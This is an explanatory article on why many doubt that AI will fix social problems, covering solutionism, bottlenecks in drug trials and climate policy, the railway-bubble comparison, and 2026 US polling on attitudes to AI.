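# Doubts that AI will solve social problems, and the comparison with railways and earlier technology booms

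## What do sceptics mean when they say AI will not fix social problems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed human thought, such as writing, programming or reading a scan. The companies that build the most capable systems have promised that AI will also end diseases, halt climate change and spread wealth, and they are spending very large sums on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it. Many people doubt these promises, and many compare the spending with the railway booms of the nineteenth century, when investors paid for more track than the traffic could support.

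One of the promises came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In September 2024, Altman (2024) argued in *The Intelligence Age* that the method behind current AI works, that it improves predictably with more computing power, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be a few thousand days away. He expected "astounding triumphs" to become commonplace in time, and listed fixing the climate first, followed by a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. Capital Brief's *Altman's AI utopia* quoted the full sentence containing this list.

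The journalist James Temple responded within a week in MIT Technology Review. Temple (2024) wrote that nobody is in a position to make that promise, and that anyone who makes it about climate change misunderstands the nature of the problem, because technical breakthroughs alone cannot stop global warming. He was more frustrated by the implication that AI's heavy use of electricity today hardly matters because AI will later give everyone abundant clean power.

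Altman said that the triumphs would come incrementally, and set no date for the climate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, has since set one for disease. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible. Anthropic's seven founders were more cautious in their letter to the same investors, which said AI could bring cures "within reach". Before a cure within reach can eliminate a disease, it still has to pass its trials, and somebody has to make it, pay for it and get it to patients. Much of the disagreement about AI and social problems concerns these remaining steps.

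### Technological fixes and solutionism

The argument is about sixty years old. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, made the case for what he called the technological fix. He meant a technical device used to solve a social problem without first changing behaviour, institutions or politics. His most ambitious example was nuclear energy, which he had hoped would permanently end quarrels over scarce raw materials by making energy so cheap that nations would not need to learn to share.

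According to Sean Johnston, a historian of the idea, in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018), Weinberg hinted that engineers might one day replace social scientists, and perhaps even lawmakers and religious leaders, as society's best problem solvers. Yet Weinberg, who coined the term "technological fix", was less sure of such fixes than some of his successors. In a passage quoted in Newberry's encyclopedia entry, *Technological Fix*, he conceded that they are "at best temporary expedients" and create new problems as they solve old ones.

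Solutionism is critics' name for the habit of treating every social problem as one that technology can solve. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the term in 2013, and few people apply it to themselves. The investor Marc Andreessen came close when he declared that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) opens its account of such beliefs with this quotation and gives the example of a solutionist who thinks that AI tutors can solve unequal schooling.

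Altman made nearly that kind of promise in September 2025, when he suggested in *Abundant Intelligence* that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI might work out how to cure cancer or provide customised tutoring to every student on Earth. Whether the tutoring suggestion is solutionism depends on what one claims tutoring will do. One can claim that a patient tutor helps a child with fractions without claiming to fix a social problem, and Pérez-Urbina grants that AI is promising as an aid to teaching. It is solutionism to claim that tutors will close the gap between rich and poor schools, because that leaves out who teaches in those schools, who funds them and what the children's home lives are like. A person can therefore support a particular technological fix, on evidence, without being a solutionist.

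Leading AI executives also disagree with one another. Pérez-Urbina coded 14 texts they published between 2017 and 2025, sentence by sentence, and found a broad range of positions, which moved further apart after ChatGPT launched. Faith in technology as the superior answer became more common over the same period. One recurring tactic was to admit a risk and then offer more technology as the remedy. The coding rests on one researcher's reading of a small set of texts, and Pérez-Urbina presents the results as a rough guide to what deserves closer reading.

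### Three different doubts

People who say that AI will not fix social problems may mean any of three things. Some doubt that AI can do the technical work (the capability doubt). Others think it can, but that something other than technical work is holding back the solution (the bottleneck doubt). A bottleneck is the slowest step in a process, and it limits how much the whole process speeds up when other steps get faster. A third group expects the solution to arrive but thinks the gains will go to the wrong people (the distribution doubt).

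If an AI system designed a drug that could cure one common cancer, that would settle the capability doubt, at least for that cancer. The bottleneck doubt would remain, because doctors would still need five years to learn whether patients stay well for that long. If the trial succeeded but the drug cost more than most of the world's patients could pay, the distribution doubt would prove correct. A more capable model is therefore a good answer to the first doubt but may not answer the other two at all.

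AI's progress by December 2026 has made the doubt about its capabilities much weaker, at least for work that a computer can do. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. The doubt remains stronger for manual work. In Transformer's August 2026 article *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, the biotechnology executive Jacob Kimmel said that robots still struggle at the laboratory bench.

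The doubt about bottlenecks is harder to dispel, and Altman has clearly stated the opposing view. In June 2025 he wrote that intelligence and energy "have been the fundamental limiters on human progress for a long time", and that with both in abundance "(and good governance)" we could in theory have anything else. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reprinted the passage in *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025). Sceptics such as Temple would treat governance, which Altman mentions only in brackets, as the main constraint. If they are right, more intelligence and energy would add to the supply of things that were already less scarce than good governance.

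In medicine the slow steps are often physical. Transformer contrasted cancer with protein structure, where AI had one of its great successes. In July 2021 the company DeepMind released the shapes its AlphaFold system had predicted for every protein in the human body. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a large, clean collection of structures that biologists had spent decades working out by hand, and scientists already had ways to check its answers. No such collection exists for cancer, a name for more than 200 diseases. Researchers have to produce much of the data in living bodies, which means waiting for those bodies to age and fall ill.

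Amodei replies that AI will produce drugs so effective that regulators should be ready to approve them faster. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, objects that making a drug more likely to work does not shorten the time needed to prove that it does. A trial could end sooner if it measured a biomarker, a sign in the blood or tissue that reliably predicts survival, instead of waiting to see how long patients survive. AI could help find and confirm such biomarkers, but the data would have to come from human trials, which for now run at their present pace. Sceptics can reasonably question how quickly AI will help and what else is needed, but this bottleneck does not make AI useless in medicine. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people do.

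Sceptics usually say that AI cannot solve climate change without policy. John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said of AI, in an article from MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that "by itself, it does not solve, and may worsen the climate problem", and added that sound policies are needed. The energy modeller Samuel Dotson was blunter in titling his piece for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change* (2026). He also emphasised the water, power and metals that data centres consume. Elsayed-Ali (2025) sounds more hopeful, arguing that AI can help countries meet critical climate targets if well-made policies limit its environmental harm. The hopeful and gloomy views differ less than their tone suggests, because both leave the deciding role to governments.

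Some people inside the AI companies share the doubt about distribution. Altman warned in *The Intelligence Age* that if computing power stays scarce, AI could become a tool for rich people and a cause of wars, as heise online reported in *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. His remedy was cheaper computing power, a fair example of the tactic Pérez-Urbina describes. By August 2026 he was mocking rivals who offer the public cures and cheap goods in return for its say over the future. His parody of their pitch began "Dear peasants," and he called the pitch terrible. The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026) set the parody beside his own promise about cancer from the year before.

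Amodei had conceded that same month that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would win people over. An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies regularly deliver medical advances and are still among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying and secrecy, and on who shares the gains and who ends up with the power. Constantin (2026) recounts the exchange in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. The employee's point is strong because Amodei was addressing doubts about what AI can do, while his critics were by then asking who would benefit from it.

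Public arguments tend to mix these objections together. When Amodei's video came out, TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) noted that AI had yet to cure any disease (capability) and reported medical experts' point that long trials rule out a complete cure within ten years (bottleneck). It also quoted a biotechnology executive who thought such talk in a share offering reeked "of desperation", a comment on motive that fits none of the three categories. Another objection outside these categories comes from Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored. She carries a mutation that gives her a roughly one in four chance of breast cancer, but has written that she would still wait a little longer for a cure if the delay let people approach the new technology more carefully. She is concerned about the risks of hurrying,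 and need not doubt that AI can deliver.

### The railway comparison

The comparison with railways starts with their financing. Broadly, investors in the nineteenth century built more track than paying traffic could support, and many of them were ruined, but the track stayed in use. Thompson (2025), in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, discussed the American case with the historian Richard White, who has written a history of the lines built across the West from the 1860s. Railway managers in the east calculated early on that these lines would never pay for themselves. The promoters went ahead with government help and borrowed money, sometimes accepting only 75 or 80 dollars for a bond on which they would owe 100. Crashes followed in 1873 and in each of the next two decades.

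For investors, this history is a warning that a technology can change a continent and still bankrupt the people who financed it. The same history can reassure the public, on the argument that everyone else keeps the railway even if the shareholders lose their money. Thompson leans towards the warning, though he also credits the western lines with settling the West and giving rise to the modern corporation. White's verdict that these lines "created modernity as much by their failure as their success" gives some support to both views. But White also counts two depressions among the results, so the losses spread beyond the bondholders.

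A toll bridge can be a bad investment for its owners and still be worth building. Suppose a company borrows 100 million dollars to build one, and tolls bring in 3 million a year after upkeep. The private return, which is what the owners earn, is 3 per cent. If the lenders charge 6 per cent, the company fails. But drivers save time and fuel worth 4 million a year more than they pay in tolls. Villagers on the far bank who never cross the river also benefit, because an ambulance can now reach them, while households beside the approach road have to live with noise. Economists call such benefits and costs spillovers, because they fall on people other than the owner and the customers. If the spillovers add up to a net gain of 2 million a year, the social return, which is what society as a whole gains, is 3 plus 4 plus 2 million a year, or 9 per cent. If a new owner then buys the bridge from the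 bankrupt company for 40 million, the same tolls earn 7.5 per cent, and the bridge stays open throughout.

Bubbles are also often confused with overbuilding. A bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what later earnings justify, followed by a collapse. For example, shares in the bridge company might triple on rumours of a new town across the river, then crash when nobody builds the town. Overbuilding means building more infrastructure than paying customers will use for years, as when three companies each build a bridge and there is only enough traffic for one. Either can happen without the other, though the railway booms are remembered for both.

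People who use the railways to reassure the public are in effect claiming that AI resembles the first bridge, with a poor private return and a good social one. They may be right, but bankruptcy does not prove that the social return is good. If two surplus bridges use up labour and materials that could have built a hospital, the social return is poor too. Owners can also raise their private return at everyone else's expense. White told Thompson that the western railways could not compete with a steamship company that carried goods between the coasts, and eventually bought it to raise rates.

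Even a high social return would not settle the dispute between Altman and Temple, because an investment can benefit society greatly and still leave particular social problems unsolved. A bridge, for example, may save a town enough time and bring in enough trade to be worth many times its cost, yet not help the town's sick people or its poorest families, whose problems were not caused by the lack of a river crossing.

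## How many people doubt AI, and what do they doubt?

Most of the sceptics quoted so far are specialists, but the American public is wary of AI too. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 per cent expected a positive effect, 40 per cent a negative one, and 31 per cent equal amounts of good and bad. The other 13 per cent were not sure.

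In October, an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57 per cent called it bad and 42 per cent good. Seventeen per cent chose "extremely bad" and only 2 per cent "extremely good". Both overall shares were far higher than in Pew's poll eight months earlier, and the share calling AI good was more than double. The difference is more likely to come from the answers offered than from a change in opinion, since Pew included a middle option and nearly everyone in the October poll picked a side.

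### How the question changes the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026, because small changes in wording can shift results a good deal. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. Only 9 per cent of people gave a positive answer in Pew's June survey and in one by Gallup and Bentley University, both of which offered a middle option. In Pew's survey, 37 per cent chose that option.

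The table shows Roser's figures alongside Pew's from February. The share of negative views in Gallup's poll comes from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran two surveys in 2026, and the table gives results from the first.

| Survey (2026) | Adults | Question, in brief | Positive | Negative | In between, unsure or no answer |
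|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 | Effect on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | Effect on the US over ten years | 17% | 42% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | More good or more harm | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Gallup and Bentley, 4–11 May | 3,270 | More good or more harm | 9% | nearly 40% | about half |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More excited or more concerned | 9% | 52% | 38% |
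| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | 1% |

A rough calculation from the first and last rows suggests that undecided people lean slightly towards AI when they have to choose. If opinion did not change between February and October, then of the 44 per cent who took no side when Pew asked, about 26 points went to "good" and 17 to "bad". This is only a guess, since Pew asked about the next 20 years and Ipsos did not, but it is a reason not to count everyone in the middle as a sceptic.

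Roser left out opt-in polls, which rely on online panels that anyone can join. The five surveys in the comparison used random samples. Quinnipiac called randomly generated telephone numbers, and the other four surveys used panels recruited at random, mostly by post. To show how opt-in polls can mislead, Roser cites one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own panel, 3 per cent agreed. An error of 17 points would be larger than most of the year-to-year changes in opinion about AI that pollsters report.

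The share of people who say AI is developing too fast hardly depends on how the question is worded. In February, 63 per cent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 16 per cent said they were not sure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll, published in October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which almost everyone gave a definite answer. In that poll, 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

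### Has doubt grown?

The website gentic.news reported that the 16 per cent in Pew's February survey was down from 37 per cent in 2024 and 45 per cent in 2022. Pew's figures do not support this. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) prints earlier results beside many of its questions, but has none for the question about society. The closest earlier question, from August 2024, was about AI's effect on the United States. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that 17 per cent of the public answered positive and 35 per cent negative. Hopes were therefore already low in 2024, and the negative share may have risen a little since. The mistake may have come from Pew's 2021 results, where the numbers 37 and 45 appear for a different question.

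In that 2021 survey Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned, and it has repeated the question almost every year since. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. The share had risen to 52 per cent by August 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, even though AI became far more capable over those three years.

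Other measures did get worse. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 in a year, after two years of improving attitudes. Ignorance doesn't obviously explain the rise, because Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* also found that 70 per cent of people considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs within 20 years rose from 64 to 71 per cent in Pew's surveys, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5 per cent.

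### Good for me, bad for society

People are less gloomy about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. In the October poll, 50 per cent said that AI was good for them personally and 49 per cent that it was bad, a difference within Ipsos's margin of error of 2 points, or 2.8 for questions that only half the sample answered. In February, Pew found that 23 per cent expected a positive effect on themselves and 31 per cent a negative one, compared with 16 and 40 per cent for society. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life but only 37 per cent called it good for society.

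Experience may explain part of this gap. About 61 per cent of chatbot users told Pew that chatbots made them more productive, and 9 per cent said the opposite. Hardly anyone can directly observe AI's effect on the whole job market, so people rely on the news. People also tend to rate their own lives more favourably than the state of their country, on crime and the economy as well as on technology, so part of the gap may have little to do with AI.

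Both judgements may also be right. A tool can help its user while harming others through a spillover, like the noise from the toll bridge. Someone looking for work can use a chatbot to write 50 application letters in an evening and will probably benefit. If every applicant does the same, employers receive more letters than they can read and nobody's chances improve. Each applicant could then truthfully tell a pollster that the chatbot was useful and that AI had made hiring worse.

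The word "society" may also make people think of more alarming things. When researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, 48.6 per cent saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7 per cent saw it as that risky for the average American. Society consists largely of average people, so respondents were perhaps thinking of elections or trust in the news when they answered about society.

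### Which benefits do people expect?

People's hopes are highest for science and medicine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, described Americans as optimistic about scientific advances, although pessimism outweighed optimism overall. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71 per cent said AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, 78 per cent said they were trying to replace human workers, and 78 per cent said they were trying to gain more power for themselves. Many respondents must have agreed with all three statements.

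Pew's 2024 survey asked about AI's effect on ten areas of life, and the public was most optimistic about medical care. Even there, only 44 per cent expected a positive effect, compared with 84 per cent of the AI experts Pew also surveyed. Among the public, 23 per cent expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs and 21 per cent expected one on the economy.

People are less hopeful that AI will make patients healthier. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults about the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reported that 37 per cent expected it to improve patients' health, 36 per cent expected it to make their health worse, and 26 per cent thought it would make little difference. The overall result had barely changed since 2022. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI in this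 way, while 30 per cent were comfortable with it.

Acceptance of AI depended heavily on the task. About 78 per cent would accept AI translating for patients, though most of them wanted a person to check the result. Only 5 per cent would let it decide insurance claims by itself, and 46 per cent wanted it to have no part in those decisions.

Answers also varied with income. Among people with high incomes, 55 per cent expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25 per cent of those with low incomes. Another 41 per cent of the low-income group expected it to do harm. Yam and colleagues did not establish why. Poorer patients may doubt the technology, or they may doubt that anyone will use it for their benefit, which is close to the distribution doubt described in the first section.

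Expectations for work are lower still. The Michigan radio station WKJC, which carried ABC's story in full, reported that 34 per cent saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, but only 20 per cent saw a big chance of it making people more productive, and 38 per cent saw little or no chance of that. This is hard to reconcile with what chatbot users told Pew about their own productivity, unless people think chatbots are convenient for individuals but do not make society as a whole more productive. Only 13 per cent saw a big chance of AI creating many new jobs, while 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many.

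*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience, which found that people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs. In the Ipsos poll, 54 per cent saw a high risk of AI increasing economic inequality. Rich and poor answered similarly, but 66 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk, compared with 36 per cent of Republicans.

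Pollsters have asked much less about climate change and poverty. I found no question on whether AI will help with either problem among those Pew published from its February survey, or in ABC's account of the October poll. Pew did ask in 2024 about AI's effect on the environment, and found men more hopeful than women. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, described a 2025 poll in which about a third of people thought AI would do more to hurt the environment than to help it, and 72 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about its environmental impact. Someone could be concerned about the impact of data centres and still believe that AI will design better batteries. The question about inequality is the closest to one about poverty, but it is a weak substitute because the lowest incomes can rise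 while the gap widens.

### Who is most wary?

Young adults are among the heaviest users of AI and the most negative about it. In the October poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. *AI optimism fades among young adults* (Axios, 2026) reported that 55 per cent of adults under 30 in Pew's June survey were more concerned than excited about AI, up 24 points from 2021. The share of young adults who expected medical AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2026, while people aged 65 and over became more hopeful.

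Use of chatbots has risen while attitudes to AI have stayed poor or become worse. Pew found that 33 per cent of adults used chatbots in 2024 and 49 per cent in February 2026, though it changed the question in between, which may explain part of the rise. There is little sign that familiarity is winning over the young. Among adults who did not use chatbots, 60 per cent gave lack of interest as a major reason and 54 per cent gave worry about their personal information, while 29 per cent said they did not know how to use them.

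Democrats are warier of AI than Republicans, though many in both parties are concerned. Roser notes that 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans in Pew's June survey were more concerned than excited about AI. In the October poll, 63 per cent of Democrats called AI bad for society, while 51 per cent of Republicans called it good and 47 per cent called it bad.

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively seems to depend partly on who is in office. In August 2024, under a Democratic president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence. By February 2026, with Donald Trump as president, the figures were 61 and 74 per cent. Confidence in AI companies, which had been about equal in the two parties two years earlier, also split along party lines. Even so, majorities in both parties told Ipsos that the federal government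 was doing too little to regulate AI.

Some of this unease is about local data centres. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* reported that, of 8,512 adults surveyed in January 2026, 39 per cent thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment and 4 per cent thought they were mostly good. The split was almost the same on home energy costs, but more people saw benefits than harm for local jobs and tax revenue.

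By October, 66 per cent of Americans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community. The small gap suggests that most opponents object to new data centres wherever they are built, not just near their homes. Opposition to a local data centre reached 81 per cent among Democrats and 80 per cent among people under 30, but a majority of Republicans, 58 per cent, also opposed one.

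### What a negative answer leaves open

None of these surveys measured how many people think AI cannot solve social problems. Someone can expect AI to cure several cancers and still call it bad for society because they think it will destroy jobs. Someone else may use a chatbot every day and call AI good without ever having imagined that it would help the poor. The surveys also covered only the United States, so they cannot show whether Americans are unusually wary.

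Many of the public's fears depend on AI being powerful. In the October poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of it causing human extinction. People who believe this can hardly think AI is too weak for difficult technical work, though the 38 per cent who expect little or no gain in productivity may doubt its abilities. Doubts about who will benefit are easier to find than doubts about ability, and appear in the answers on inequality and jobs.

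The doubt about bottlenecks outside the technical work barely appears in the polls, because pollsters have hardly ever asked about it. Many people lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, but that concerns restraining the technology, and is weak evidence of whether they think hospitals or ministries could use it well. A pollster could find out by asking people to suppose that AI had designed a working cancer drug, and then asking whether they would expect to get it within ten years and, if not, what would stand in the way.

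## Why might a better tool leave a social problem unsolved?

A tool can work perfectly and still leave a social problem largely unsolved. Steps that the tool doesn't speed up may take most of the time, or the people who have to use it may be too few or too poorly supported to benefit much from it. People may disagree about what would count as a solution. The tool may also draw money and attention away from remedies that already work. Critics of technological fixes have made all four arguments, none of which depends on AI being weak.

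### Bottlenecks

A short formula gives the effect of a bottleneck. Suppose one step takes up a share p of the total time, and somebody makes that step s times faster. The whole process then takes

(1 − p) + p/s

of the time it took before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in the 1960s to show how little a computer might gain from extra processors.

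A hypothetical treatment takes ten years to reach patients, two of them spent on discovery, so p is 0.2. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall to 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of ten years, or 8.2 years. Even instant discovery would leave eight years. Halving the time that trials, approval and manufacture take would save four years, twice as much as instant discovery would.

But the formula covers only one treatment at a time. If AI found 20 good drugs in the time it used to take to find one, and hospitals tested them side by side, patients would still wait about eight years but would then get all 20. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so better candidates would also yield more treatments from the same number of trials. The number of cures could rise a lot even if each one came slowly, provided there were enough patients, doctors and money for the extra trials.

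Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the fullest reply to the bottleneck argument, though it accepts much of it. Amodei argues that more intelligence helps little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five limits on what extra intelligence can do: the fixed speed of cells, animals and machinery; missing data; systems too chaotic to predict; human constraints such as laws and habits; and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but thinks it will find ways around many of them over time, for example by designing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments or by helping to improve the clinical trial system.

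Amodei thinks trials are slow in large part because drugs are weak. When a cancer drug extends life by only a few months, researchers need a huge study to tell the benefit from chance. The usual statistical rule of thumb supports him, since a drug with twice the benefit needs about a quarter as many patients to prove it. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. He thinks delays of about a year per drug would be compatible with his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. If the eight slow years in the example shrank to one, the treatment would take 1.2 years.

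Teslo's objection still applies, because a smaller trial is not always shorter. The vaccine trials finished quickly partly because COVID was spreading fast, so volunteers given a placebo soon fell ill. A drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy 50-year-olds would take years to test, however well it worked. Amodei accepts this about ageing, but hopes biomarkers and better laboratory models will shorten the wait.

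He is also more confident that AI can invent new technologies than that it can deal with inequality and economic growth, which depend more on people. He names corruption and weak institutions among the obstacles in poor countries, and he sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour democracy and peace. Even in health, he guesses that perhaps half of the benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. The essay concedes considerably more to the sceptics on social problems than his 2026 video for investors did.

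The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main delay comes later, in getting people and organisations to use AI well. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats inventing AI methods, building products, and the spread of those products through society, or diffusion, as separate stages. They expect diffusion to take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely showed up in productivity figures. Factories did not gain much from them until owners had rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

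Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower progress where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model had partly learned to spot patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. A better model might avoid this error, but a hospital would still have to test it on its own wards before relying on it.

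Some of the evidence in *AI as Normal Technology* is getting old. The paper cites a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and use has grown since. A critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies. That is a fair point about how deep the change will eventually go, but gradual effects could still come too late for someone who needs a treatment in the next few years.

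### Amplification

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, argues that technology amplifies the intentions and capacities people already have but does not replace missing ones. The usual example is laptops given to schools with untrained teachers.

Toyama's thesis amounts to a claim that technology mostly multiplies what people can already do, which can widen inequality. Suppose a strong school produces 10 units of learning and a weak one 2. A tool that doubles whatever the staff can do raises them to 20 and 4, so both schools improve but the gap grows from 8 to 16. A school with no working teachers gains nothing, because twice zero is zero. If the tool instead added 5 units everywhere, regardless of staff, the schools would reach 15 and 7, and the weak one would more than triple its output.

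In April 2026, Deepak Varuvel Dennison and Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University made a similar case about AI in *Why AI alone cannot fix social problems*, an essay for the news site Rest of World. They acknowledged growing evidence of productivity gains from AI, according to Developments Today's *The strongest critique of “AI will fix it” is not anti-technology*. But in a passage quoted in the blog post *AI is not a magic wand and it won’t fix your problems*, they wrote that "efficiency alone does not strengthen public systems" unless the underlying capacity improves too.

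Their field cases also appear in a longer study, *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 developers and specialists from eight AI projects across seven countries. One project, PROMPTS, answers text messages from expectant and new mothers in Africa and has reached about 350,000 women. Its staff signed agreements with county governments before launching, ran the service under each county's name so that mothers would trust it, and passed medical questions to human experts. At an Indian hospital, counsellors showed patients how to use CataractBot, and doctors reviewed every message before it went out.

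Only volunteers promoted VetBot, an advice service for Indian farmers, and no government or other formal institution backed it. It had fewer than 500 users. Farmers in Tamil Nadu used local words for "fever" that the software did not recognise. The developers tried adding the words one by one, but eventually asked the farmers to use standard Tamil.

VetBot's small reach is weaker evidence than it looks, because the service launched only in 2025, the year of the interviews, while PROMPTS started in 2023. The researchers chose the eight projects themselves, and two of the researchers had helped build three of the systems, although a colleague with fewer ties did the interviews. The cases fit Toyama's thesis, but they can't show how VetBot would have done with a ministry's support.

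*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,043 teachers in Indian government schools who used AI to plan lessons. The teachers spent less time planning, felt less stress and moved towards lessons with more activities, but staff shortages and paperwork prevented broader changes in teaching. Some of the time they saved had gone on written plans that officials required as proof of preparation. Officials could have saved teachers some of that time without AI by requiring fewer plans.

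In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite one count in which AI projects for social purposes grew from 170 in 2018 to more than 600 in 2023, and another in which 72 per cent never leave research and development. They asked 26 researchers, most at universities in rich countries, what gets in the way.

Many of the answers had little to do with algorithms. Universities reward published papers, so a doctoral student who spends months getting a system to work for a charity may fall behind classmates who publish three papers a year. Volunteers learn to use the software and then leave. One team worked for months before discovering that its partner had never collected the data the project needed. Another waited a year and a half for a hospital contact who did not answer emails, then found a better partner at a different hospital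 and applied for a grant within three months. Researchers may be inclined to blame their partners rather than their own models, though they also criticized the career incentives in their own profession.

The best reply to Toyama is that AI, unlike a laptop, can supply some of the missing skill itself. In an interview with the magazine D+C, one advocate gave the example of children whose parents cannot help with homework or afford a tutor. On this view, even an AI tutor that sometimes makes things up is better than no support.

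Some evidence supports this view. J-PAL's *AI for social good*, from a research network known for randomised trials, reports that text messages and an AI-powered helpdesk in Kenya improved pregnant women's knowledge, their preparation for birth and the care they and their babies received afterwards. In India, according to *Chatbots for the bottom 4bn*, personalised computer lessons especially helped pupils who were far behind, the opposite of what we would expect if technology simply multiplied existing advantages. Results do not always carry over, however. J-PAL also describes an American chatbot for new university students that raised enrolment in one setting, but only for some students in another.

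If these findings hold up, the strict version of the thesis is wrong, because technology can sometimes make up for missing skills. A milder version is still plausible. A child needs a phone, electricity and a reason to study before an AI tutor can help, and the people with the fewest teachers often lack these too. The UN Development Programme's *Seeing Around the Bend* reports AI use of 27.5 per cent in the richer Global North and 15.4 per cent in the poorer Global South, and a widening gap.

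### Disputed goals

Some problems last because people want different things. An AI system could give a city two new maps of its school catchment areas, one that keeps journeys short and another that mixes rich and poor children. The software can show how much time and money each map would require, but the council still has to choose, and families who live beside the best school will probably object to the second map however well it is drawn.

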